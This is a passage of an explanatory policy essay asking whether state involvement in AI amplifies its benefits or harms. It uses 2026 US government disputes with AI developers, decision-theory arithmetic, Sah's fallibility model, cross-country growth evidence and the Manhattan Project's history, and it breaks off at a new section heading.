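# Does government involvement in AI amplify its benefits or its harms? The evidence from past state technology programmes

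## What does it mean to say that government involvement amplifies a technology's effects?

Governments helped develop most of the major technologies of the twentieth century. The United States paid for the first atomic bombs, sent the first people to the Moon and built the network from which the internet grew. Some people infer a general "amplification claim" from cases like these: when a state puts its money and authority behind a technology, the technology does both more good and more harm than it otherwise would.

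The amplification claim has become a practical matter because governments are still deciding how involved to be in artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies lead the field, and a handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. These developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. If the claim is right, greater government involvement would increase both the potential benefits and the potential harms of AI.

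Testing the claim that government involvement amplifies a technology's effects requires first defining "involvement" and "amplifies". "Involvement" can mean anything from a research grant to the seizure of a company. "Amplifies" can mean at least four things, which don't all support the same policy.

### Five forms of involvement

A government can fund a technology, buy it, regulate it, direct it or own it. The US government has recently done or considered all five with AI.

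The clearest case of funding is the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort to apply AI to energy, basic science and national security. The department is building a shared platform that links supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets, and it works with companies, universities and its own national laboratories. In July 2026 it announced more than $800 million in commitments from outside partners. Officials also choose the scientific challenges, so Genesis combines funding with direction. It is a state programme, which means that a government sets its goals and budget, regardless of who does the work.

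Even a government that only buys a technology can influence it, because a large customer can bargain over what the product does. The Pentagon used Anthropic's technology under a $200 million pilot programme, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026). By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

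In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government before training models using more than 10^26 computing operations and to disclose their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development. It lapsed when the order was reversed in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to regulate themselves. Days later he put the head of US intelligence in charge of a new AI task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

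VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likened the process to a secret regulatory regime. The article named none of the models, so outsiders can't yet judge what harm the vetting prevented or caused.

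Government ownership of AI companies is still only being discussed. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct equity stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading companies each give five percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A five percent shareholder shares in the profits but can't decide what a company trains. Nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership of private firms or their assets, would be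 a far larger step.

The last form of involvement is direction, which means telling a developer what to build or what to stop building. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In its strongest form, this would be a centralised project, with a single government-led effort replacing several competing developers. No such project has displaced the companies, but the government has tried to direct them in smaller ways, as two very different episodes from 2026 show.

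### The Pentagon's threat and the NSA's request

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to grant the military unfettered use of Claude, Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms, but not to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force many other defence contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work.

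Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept and prioritise particular contracts when national defence requires it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used it to get more vaccines and ventilators. Hegseth threatened to use it for a different purpose, which a senior defence official told Axios would be to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. The steps would have been unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). One defence consultant suggested Anthropic could argue in court that the Act speeds up delivery of commercially available products, while the Pentagon was asking for custom software.

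Hegseth has a reasonable case. He held that no company should dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions, and voters can at least remove a government, which they can't do to a chief executive. Amodei's practical answer, quoted by DW, was that to Anthropic's knowledge the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models.

The government carried out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over it. In August a California judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national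 security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Defense Production Act could affect far more than one contract. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government might use that power to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. The result would resemble nationalisation, although no company would change hands. People disagree about whether a president could do this, especially without Congress or the courts.

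By contrast, the NSA's reported intervention late in the year pushed towards less development. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarised in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every lab had complied. One reported motive was that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

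Two days after the Times story, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement. They said they had consulted closely with the government over what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence for the reported request therefore comes from unnamed sources and the agency disputes it, while the companies have publicly described the consultation and the restrictions.

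This kind of involvement is better described as soft nationalisation, a process in which a government gradually gains control over an industry through many separate policies, without taking ownership of the firms. For AI, the milder measures include reporting requirements and government liaisons inside companies. Stronger ones include licences for large training runs, vetting of customers, seats on boards and control over who gets computing power. The idea began as a forecast. Some frontier developers are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, so an outright takeover would be extremely difficult, and a government can probably meet its security aims more cheaply by using these measures as the need arises.

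The forecast has held up fairly well, though control has not tightened steadily. The 2023 reporting rules are gone, and a judge threw out one attempt to punish a developer. More important for the amplification claim, government interventions have pushed the technology in different directions. In February the US government pressed Anthropic to drop safeguards, and by December it had reportedly asked the same company to hold back research. A single scale for "the amount of government involvement" would treat both as increases and miss this difference.

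### Four things that "amplify" could mean

Suppose that a technology left mostly in private hands would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, in some common unit, for a net gain of 6. What would happen to the benefit and the harm if a government got involved?

According to the scaling hypothesis, which takes "amplifies" literally, public money and staff increase all of a technology's effects, so its benefits and harms grow by the same factor.

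Under the spread hypothesis, government involvement widens the range of outcomes (their variance) without changing the average. A government that replaces many small bets with one large one might do very well or very badly, yet have the same result on average.

Under the tilt hypothesis, government involvement changes the mix of benefits and harms. Officials decide what a technology is for and which precautions its builders take, and those choices can favour either the benefits or the harms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) illustrates this by comparing a US national project with a "light-touch" world much like the present one and rating four risks in each. The national project lowers the risk of misuse by malicious actors from high to low, because fewer people get hold of dangerous systems. It raises the risk of war and the risk of a harmful political order becoming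 permanent, both from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI is high in both worlds. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour an international halt to frontier development, not measurements. They do show that "harm" covers several separate risks, and that a single multiplier may not fit all of them.

Lastly, involvement might reduce both benefits and harms. Licensing, secrecy and slow procurement can limit a technology's good uses as well as its abuses. The halt that Barnett and Scher prefer would have this effect. They rate the risks of misuse, war and loss of control as low under a halt, but list among its drawbacks that benefits would arrive more slowly.

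| Case | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less government | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Scaling (both double) | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Spread (two equally likely outcomes) | 16 or 4 | 1 or 7 | 15 or −3, average 6 |
| Tilt towards benefit | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Tilt towards harm | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Shrinking (both halve) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If government involvement multiplies benefit and harm by the same factor *k*, as in the scaling row, the net gain goes from (benefit − harm) to *k* × (benefit − harm). Its sign never changes, so the case for involvement depends entirely on whether the technology does more good than harm. People often offer the amplification claim as a warning about government, but someone who believes in pure scaling and thinks the technology does more good than harm should want as much involvement as possible. If the numbers are reversed, so that the benefit is 4 and the harm is 10, doubling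 both turns a net loss of 6 into a net loss of 12, and the same person should want government to stay out.

Scaling a technology's effects widens the gap between its possible outcomes, but this is worrying only when some of those outcomes are net losses, because scaling makes the losses larger too. If the private outcome were a net gain of either 4 or 8, doubling would make it 8 or 16. The gap would be twice as wide, but the worse result would be as good as the better one was before.

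### How a harm can reverse the result

Government involvement can still increase the net gain when harm grows a good deal faster than benefit, but there is a limit. If benefit doubles from 10 to 20, the net gain stays above its original 6 as long as harm, which started at 4, stays below 14, or 3.5 times its original level.

Some harms could use up that slack quickly. Suppose benefit grows in proportion to the scale of the effort while harm grows with its square, as it might if each new system could interfere with every other. Doubling the scale then raises benefit from 10 to 20 and harm from 4 to 16, so the net gain falls from 6 to 4. At three times the original scale, benefit is 30 and harm is 36, so the technology does more harm than good. The net gain peaks at 6.25, when the scale is 1.25 times the original. A little government involvement would therefore help slightly but a lot would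 hurt, which a study comparing only "some" involvement with "none" would miss.

Irreversible harms create a different problem, which the single-period sums leave out. Suppose the technology yields its net gain of 6 every year, but each year carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that ends the gains permanently. The gains then last 100 years on average and total 600. If government involvement doubles both the yearly gain and the chance of disaster, the technology yields 12 a year for an average of 50 years, so the average total is still 600. If involvement doubles the yearly gain but triples the chance of disaster, the average total falls to 400.

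People can reject this argument if they care less about the distant future. Someone who discounts later gains by 3 percent a year would value the original stream at about 155 and the doubled one at about 247, and so would still choose the doubling. Much of the disagreement over government and AI may come from differences in how much people value the distant future and how likely they think an irreversible disaster is. Hastings-Woodhouse regards loss of control over AI systems more powerful than people as irreversible and probably catastrophic, and concludes that developers may not get to learn by trial and error. For readers who share that view, the effect of government involvement on this one small probability matters more than all its other effects, while readers who think such a disaster very unlikely can return to the simple sums.

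### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

A researcher who measured only the net result could not tell these hypotheses apart. In the table, a tilt towards harm and a general shrinking both give a net result of 3, though the tilt produces four times as much harm. The researcher therefore needs to measure benefits and harms separately. If both rise and their ratio stays the same, that suggests scaling. A change in the ratio suggests tilt, and a fall in both suggests shrinking. Where the records allow it, the researcher should also compare several levels of government involvement, to detect any harm that grows faster than the involvement does.

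Testing the spread hypothesis requires more evidence, because a single programme can't show a spread. It takes a sizeable group of government efforts and a comparable group of private ones, chosen without regard to how they turned out. People remember the atomic bomb and the Moon landing and forget the public projects that came to nothing, so a list of well-known cases will make government look like an amplifier even if it isn't one.

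All four hypotheses also require a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened with less government involvement or a different kind. The most obvious reason is that governments seek out technologies that already look important. In the cryptography episode, for example, company researchers found the weaknesses first, and their discovery drew in the NSA. A historian who later noticed that a dangerous capability and heavy government interest appeared together would be wrong to infer that the interest had produced the danger.

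The effect of public money is also hard to isolate. Some of the partners who committed $800 million to the Genesis Mission might have spent their share on similar research anyway, in which case the programme redirected that money without adding to the total. A government may also bring forward something that companies would have built a few years later, and then its true effect is the good and harm done in those few years. Reductions in a technology's effects are the hardest to detect, because they consist of benefits and harms that never happened. If officials really have held back several AI models, nobody outside knows how those models would have helped their users or harmed other people.

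The argument over the reported pause in cryptography research is about what would have happened without it. If China could steal the labs' work but could not soon reproduce it, a pause would keep a dangerous method out of hostile hands. If foreign researchers would find the same weaknesses within months anyway, as Goldwasser's argument implies they might, a pause would mostly delay defenders. Both sides can therefore agree on everything the companies and the agency did and still disagree about whether stepping in reduced the harm.

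## Does putting decisions in fewer hands make outcomes more variable?

The spread hypothesis rests on the claim that a few powerful decision-makers in an organisation produce more extreme results than many weaker ones. The best-known version of this claim is in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991). Sah, an economist, assumed that everyone makes mistakes, some more than others, and that nobody can fully identify the more error-prone people before appointing them.

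Sah compared a society to an investment fund. If the fund picks its managers at random, gives each an equal share of the money and leaves them to work alone, its expected return is the same with one manager as with twenty, because every manager has the same expected ability. But the return varies much more with one manager, because with twenty the good ones partly make up for the bad. In the same way, a country with one all-powerful ruler may get Lee Kuan Yew, under whom Singapore prospered, or Idi Amin, under whom Uganda suffered.

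The analogy assumes that a society chooses its managers no more carefully when it has fewer of them, and that managing a large share is exactly as hard as managing a small one. Defenders of central authority reject both assumptions.

One argument is that a society that gives great power to a few people has good reason to choose them well. Imperial China chose its officials through elaborate examinations for about two thousand years. Sah replied that candidates learn to pass the test without becoming more capable, and that nobody can foresee which abilities a changing world will need. These problems limit the gain from careful selection but don't remove it. A government that hires a proven engineer to run a programme will probably do better than one that picks someone at random.

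A single authority can also coordinate work and avoid duplication, which was a leading argument for collective farms in the Soviet Union. Sah answered that coordination depends on communication, which distorts information and delays decisions. Sah also pointed out that a bad ruler can do lasting damage, because if a country's capital falls below some threshold, lenders pull out, projects stop and the economy performs badly for years. A centralised country could therefore do better in most years and still end up poorer after one terrible ruler.

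### How much the number of decision-makers matters

Suppose *n* decision-makers control equal shares of a budget and each one's result has variance σ². If the results are independent, their average has variance σ²/*n*. For example, if each result has a standard deviation (σ, a typical distance from the average) of 10, the standard deviation of the average is 10 with one decision-maker, 4.5 with five and 2.2 with twenty.

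Real decision-makers copy one another and face the same surprises, so their results are correlated. Call the correlation between any two of them ρ. The variance of the average adds up *n* terms of σ², one for each decision-maker, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair, and divides the total by *n*². This simplifies to:

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

With a correlation of 0.5, five decision-makers have a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 4.5 if they were independent. Adding more helps little, because even an unlimited number could not bring it below 7.1. Five decision-makers with this correlation give about as much protection as 1.7 independent ones. Frontier AI developers train similar kinds of model on similar data and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so replacing five of them with one state programme may increase variance much less than it would if their decisions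 were independent.

Forms of government involvement that people tend to lump together also have different effects in the formula. A centralised project reduces *n* to one. A public laboratory that works alongside the companies raises *n*, so it should make results less variable. A rule that binds every company doesn't change *n* but can raise ρ. For example, if one agency vets every developer's models, as the NSA reportedly does for some, a mistake in its tests affects every developer at once.

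### Approval by every layer, or by anyone

In Sah's fund, each manager acts alone on a separate share. In most organisations, people also approve or reject each other's proposals, and the order in which they do so affects what gets built. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every layer approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people or firms can approve it independently, so a proposal that one rejects can still go ahead if another approves it.

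Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones. A two-layer hierarchy, where both reviewers must approve, accepts 64 percent of good proposals (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 percent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). A polyarchy, where either reviewer can approve, accepts 96 percent of good proposals (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 51 percent of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

Which arrangement is better depends on how serious the mistakes are. The table starts with 1,000 good and 1,000 bad proposals. It adds a three-person committee that decides by majority vote, since Sah also studied committees.

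| Arrangement | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net, if gain and loss are equal | Net, if a good one gains 10 | Net, if a bad one costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 800 | 300 | 500 | 7,700 | −2,200 |
| Two layers, both must approve | 640 | 90 | 550 | 6,310 | −260 |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 960 | 510 | 450 | 9,090 | −4,140 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 896 | 216 | 680 | 8,744 | −1,264 |

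Independent reviewers do best when a good project is worth ten times what a bad one loses, as with a cheap experiment that might lead to a new drug. Two layers lose the least when a bad project loses ten times what a good one is worth. The committee does best when the gain and the loss are equal. It also does better than the single reviewer in every column, because it accepts more good proposals and fewer bad ones. Adding people can therefore shift a programme's balance towards benefit, as long as they judge independently and nobody has a veto.

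In this model, the polyarchy amplifies both benefits and harms. Compared with one reviewer, it accepts 20 percent more good proposals and 70 percent more bad ones. The hierarchy accepts 20 percent fewer good proposals and 70 percent fewer bad ones. If a market of competing firms resembles a polyarchy and a government department resembles a hierarchy, then moving a technology into government should reduce both its benefits and its harms, contrary to the amplification claim.

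A government with a single commander can commit everything to one idea. If any one reviewer has a 30 percent chance of approving a bad idea, a commander has a 30 percent chance of spending the whole budget on it. Five independent firms with a fifth of the money each will also spend 30 percent of it on the idea on average, but all five will fund it only about once in 400 times. A ministry where two layers must independently approve the idea will put the whole budget into it 9 percent of the time. So a government with a commander will tend to produce more extreme outcomes than one with many veto points, which will tend to dampen a technology's effects.

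People also adapt to the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz reasoned that a reviewer in a polyarchy should be stricter, because nobody will check the decision and others have already rejected some of the proposals. This would bring the 51 percent down. Layers in a hierarchy may also not be independent. If a senior official trusts the junior one's approval without reviewing the proposal, the two layers work like one.

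Veto points probably do the most damage to new ideas. Sah suggested that experts reject very good proposals more often when the proposals are unfamiliar. When photocopying became feasible, Xerox was the only major office equipment company to see an attractive market for it. If reviewers approve a good but strange idea only 30 percent of the time, 9 percent of such ideas survive two layers of review, while 51 percent are approved by at least one of two independent firms. Inventors may eventually stop proposing them. A layered state programme may therefore do well at building technology that experts already understand but badly at finding unfamiliar ideas.

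### When one bad developer is enough

Averaging protects people only if one decision-maker's success can make up for another's failure, and some harms can't be offset this way. If one laboratory releases a dangerous pathogen, careful work at other laboratories doesn't help the people who are infected.

Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing an accident that harms everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 23 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 1 percent. A single centralised project would be safer than the five developers together as long as its risk stayed below 23 percent, which is more than four times the risk of any one developer.

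Correlation makes the five developers safer as a group, although it made a group of investment managers riskier. If all five would fail in the same circumstances, the chance that at least one fails is only 5 percent. Shared safety methods might therefore protect the public even if they make the companies' results less diverse, provided that the methods work.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a developer's risk doesn't depend on its size. If each of the five companies has a fifth of the resources and a fifth of the risk, each has a 1 percent risk and together they have 4.9 percent, almost the same as the 5 percent for one project with all the resources. So the argument for concentration is strong only if a smaller developer could do as much damage as a large one. But competition might raise each company's risk by making them all hurry. An increase from 5 to 8 percent would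 bring the total to 34 percent.

Inspection could reduce this risk even if the developers were not merged into a single project. If an inspector independently caught half of the dangerous mistakes, each developer's risk would fall to 2.5 percent and the total risk to 12 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to benefits that everyone shares. If each of five laboratories has a 5 percent chance of finding a cure that everyone can use, the chance that at least one finds it is also 23 percent. Closing four of the five would therefore reduce the chance of a shared breakthrough as well as the chance of a shared disaster.

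### What national growth records show

Economists have tested Sah's conjecture mostly by comparing growth in autocracies, where few people hold power, with growth in democracies. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that growth varied more in centralised societies, both between countries and within each country over time. The fastest and slowest growing countries were both more likely to be autocracies. Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that, in Almeida and Ferreira's figures, the variance of growth was 4.5 times higher in dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large.

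Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used a much longer record covering more than 180 countries, with growth figures starting in 1790. Knutsen calculated each country's average yearly growth in income per person for every decade and sorted the decades by type of government.

| Yearly growth over a decade (percent) | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
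| Average | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Worst tenth of decades, at or below | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Worst twentieth of decades, at or below | −2.7 | −0.5 |

In one autocratic decade out of twenty, the economy shrank by about a quarter or more. Some of the gap between autocracies and democracies reflects lasting differences between countries. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself, growth was still steadier under more democratic government as measured on a finer scale of democracy, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when countries were simply classed as democracies or autocracies. The gap in long-term growth remains when researchers exclude the richer countries, so it isn't just a contrast between rich democracies and poor dictatorships.

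Autocracies differ a good deal in how many people share power. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised January 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party or other body limits the leader, as in Mexico under its long-ruling party. In a personalist autocracy, one person or a small elite holds power, as in Mobutu's Zaire. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

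This pattern fits two of the hypotheses. Institutionalised autocracies seem to differ from democracies only in spread, because their average growth is almost the same but their results vary more. Personalist autocracies have both a wide range of results and a worse average, so they also tilt towards harm. The difference of about one percentage point is large, because an extra point of growth every year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

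Blattman and colleagues then checked whether the penalty remained after controlling for lasting differences between countries, worldwide shocks and each country's income in the previous four years. These controls matter because governments often fall during recessions. A move from democracy to personalist rule was associated with a loss of about 1 percent of GDP in the first year. However, the penalty was statistically significant under only two of their six measures of personalism. Correlations between the measures are only 0.12 to 0.46, so which regimes count as personalist depends on the measure used. The most secure finding is that where autocracies do worse than democracies, the personalist ones account for the difference.

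Knutsen found that single-party autocracies grew about a percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, where one person rules. Countries with well-organised parties also grew faster, but those with stronger legislative checks on the ruler did not, which Knutsen called surprising. These results don't support relying on a strong legislature to offset the risks of one-person rule, and they give reason to doubt that adding an oversight committee is enough to make a powerful programme safe.

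Even autocracies that achieve fast growth may serve their people's long-term interests poorly. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) covers more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. It measures how far each government served those interests by combining six indicators, including the priority given to health, education and other public goods. Growth again varied more among autocracies, but democracies did better on the combined measure across the whole range, and few autocracies scored very well. Some of the indicators come close to describing democracy itself, which could have tilted the result in favour of democracies, but a narrower version with three indicators gave much the same result.

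A technology programme could follow the same pattern. Leaders who stake their reputation on one visible goal may achieve it spectacularly but do badly at everything else, and a study that measured only that goal would miss the failures.

### Whether leaders are the cause

Sah attributes the wide range of results among autocracies to the difference between good and bad rulers. If that is right, growth should change when the ruler changes and stay fairly steady in between. Easterly (2011) tested this in *Benevolent Autocrats* and found that growth swings widely even under the same autocrat.

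In Easterly's post-war sample, yearly growth within one autocrat's term had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, and the average growth rates of different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Chance could account for most of that second spread. Most leaders serve only a few years, so their averages would differ even if they had no influence on growth. When Easterly simulated a world in which leaders made no difference, their averages still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. In a longer sample going back to 1858, the figure was 5.7 points in the real data and 4.0 in the simulation, which leaves more room for an effect of leaders. In both samples, differences between leaders explained a smaller share of the variation in autocracies than in democracies.

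Easterly thought a better explanation was that democracies are better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in the price of a major export. Autocracies are also more likely to be poor, to depend on exporting raw materials, to go to war and to keep unreliable statistics, all of which make measured growth more erratic. Once Easterly took such traits into account, autocracy no longer reliably predicted variance.

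Leaders seem to matter somewhat. The strongest evidence comes from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who studied growth after leaders died in office from illness or accident, because the state of the economy is unlikely to cause such deaths. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) summarises their result as a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in leaders' effects on yearly growth. It also finds that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, but only about 45 of 650 individual leaders had an effect, good or bad, that could be distinguished from zero.

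So Sah's mechanism is probably real, but it explains only part of the gap between autocracies and democracies. Good leaders are also hard to tell from bad ones, which weakens the case for relying on careful selection. If economists with decades of data can't rank most national leaders, a government will struggle to know whether it has put the right person in charge of a new technology, or even to judge that person's record afterwards.

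### From dictatorships to a programme inside a democracy

None of these studies looked at a technology programme. To apply them to one, we have to assume that concentrating power over a project works like concentrating power over a country, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

In a democracy, the legislature can cut a programme director's budget, superiors can dismiss the director and courts can intervene. The split court rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show both the strength and the limits of these checks. An autocrat can also ruin many industries at once, whereas a failed programme usually wastes its own budget and leaves the rest of the economy running.

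Easterly's preferred explanation, that autocracies grow erratically because they handle outside shocks badly, applies least well to a single centralised programme. A democracy that centralises one programme keeps most of its ability to absorb shocks. If this explanation is right, the growth studies give almost no reason to expect the programme's results to be more variable.

Blattman and colleagues describe two other mechanisms. Subordinates who fear a ruler hide bad news, and rulers may prefer loyal people to able ones. Both can occur without a dictator, in any organisation with a powerful head and few outside critics. Secrecy makes them more likely because it keeps out the journalists, rival scientists and legislators who would otherwise notice mistakes. A secret military programme under one commander is therefore more like a personalist autocracy than an openly reviewed research agency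 is, even if the same elected government runs both.

Private companies can also concentrate decisions in a few hands. Meta, for example, has a single controlling shareholder. Moving a technology from a company with one dominant founder to an agency with several independent reviewers would put decisions in more hands, which should make results less extreme if Sah's argument is right. The effect of government involvement on variability therefore depends on who would decide in each case and how freely they could disagree.

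The growth records therefore provide modest evidence that a government programme would make results more variable, but only if it replaces independent decision-makers with a single authority. The arithmetic of averaging supports this more directly, since it applies to any group whose results can offset one another. It doesn't show how large the effect would be, because nobody has measured how correlated AI developers' results are.

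### When more variance is worth having

Higher variance can be desirable when the expected result is bad, though people usually treat it as a drawback. Suppose that a technology's net result follows a bell curve, and that the expected result is a net loss of 3. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance of a net gain is only 7 percent. With a standard deviation of 6, it is 31 percent. Now suppose that the expected result is a net gain of 6. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 6 then increases the chance of a net loss from about 0.1 percent to 16 percent. Someone who expects the present course to end in disaster can therefore reasonably prefer a gamble that an optimist would consider reckless.

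This explains part of the disagreement over AI. Hastings-Woodhouse and others who think companies are likely to lose control of their systems see little worth protecting in the default. They might also point out that one developer can keep advancing the technology even if all the others stop. If five companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a danger and stopping, the chance that all five stop is only about 3 percent. With a single director, it is 50 percent. But a regulator with the power to halt every developer would have the same 50 percent chance without running a project itself, so this argument supports a central power to stop development and only indirectly supports a central project. It also assumes that the director is no more reckless than the companies.

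A pessimist who favours the gamble must also believe that some of its possible outcomes are good. If Barnett and Scher are right that a US national project would leave a high risk of losing control of AI, the project would add new dangers without doing much to reduce that risk.

The value of a gamble also depends on whether people can abandon it if it goes badly. Take the earlier example in which private development brings a net gain of 6 a year, while a government programme is equally likely to bring 15 or −3. Over ten years, private development yields 60. Suppose the government can see after one year which result it has, and can go back to private development if the result is bad. The good case then yields 150 and the bad case yields 51 (one year at −3 and nine at 6), for an average of about 100. If the government can't go back, the bad case yields −30 and the average falls to 60, the same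 as private development, so the programme's advantage in this example comes entirely from being able to stop.

Variance is worth much more in research than in deployment, because a laboratory can drop a failed experiment, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after criminals have copied it. A government can also make its own programme harder to reverse by absorbing private developers' staff and computing capacity. A bad result could then last for years after officials recognise it, whereas a government that leaves private developers working can return to what they have built.

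## What came of the state programmes that built nuclear and biological weapons?

The atomic bomb is the best-known product of a state programme, but it is hard to use as evidence on whether government involvement amplifies a technology's benefits or harms. Private industry would almost certainly never have built a nuclear weapon, so there is no private version to compare it with. Historians can still weigh the good and the harm that followed, and ask how much of each came from the way governments work.

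### How a laboratory discovery became a weapon

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms can split in two. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the split releases a great deal of energy, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany was probably supporting such research. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history, Gosling (2010) recounts that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, then set up a committee in October 1939. The army took charge in 1942 and had a working bomb three years later.

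Nobody knew in advance which method of making the bomb's material would succeed, so the army paid for several at once. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used different methods, cost $512 million and $478 million, and a third cost $16 million. The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, cost $390 million. These four plants accounted for 74 percent of the spending, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

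The Manhattan Project complicates the link between central control and risky bets. It had one commander, General Leslie Groves, but he had enough money to back rival methods. If each of four methods had an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 94 percent. A central programme can therefore reduce its chance of failure if it has a large budget and its director doesn't pick a favourite too early.

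More than 500,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, though high turnover meant that far fewer worked on it at any one time. Oak Ridge grew to about 75,000 people but was not on any map. Managers told workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, and most workers had no idea what they were making. The bomb still accounted for only about 0.6 percent of what the war cost the United States, less than the country spent on small arms, according to Brookings' figures.

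Companies did much of the work. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how they even built and managed the workers' towns. But no company would have started the project alone. It would have had to pay for several huge plants before anyone could show that one of them worked, and its only lawful customer would have been a government. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, took the job for a fee of one dollar, but only after the government promised to cover its costs and protect it from claims for damages.

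Government backing didn't guarantee success either. Scientists in at least six countries were studying fission early in the war, but only the United States had a bomb by 1945. Gosling explains that Germany occupied France, Britain lacked the resources and sent its scientists to join the Americans, Japan ran short of materials, and German officials never settled on a coherent strategy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Without the Manhattan Project, some government would probably still have built a bomb, but several years later and perhaps after the war.

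### After the German threat ended

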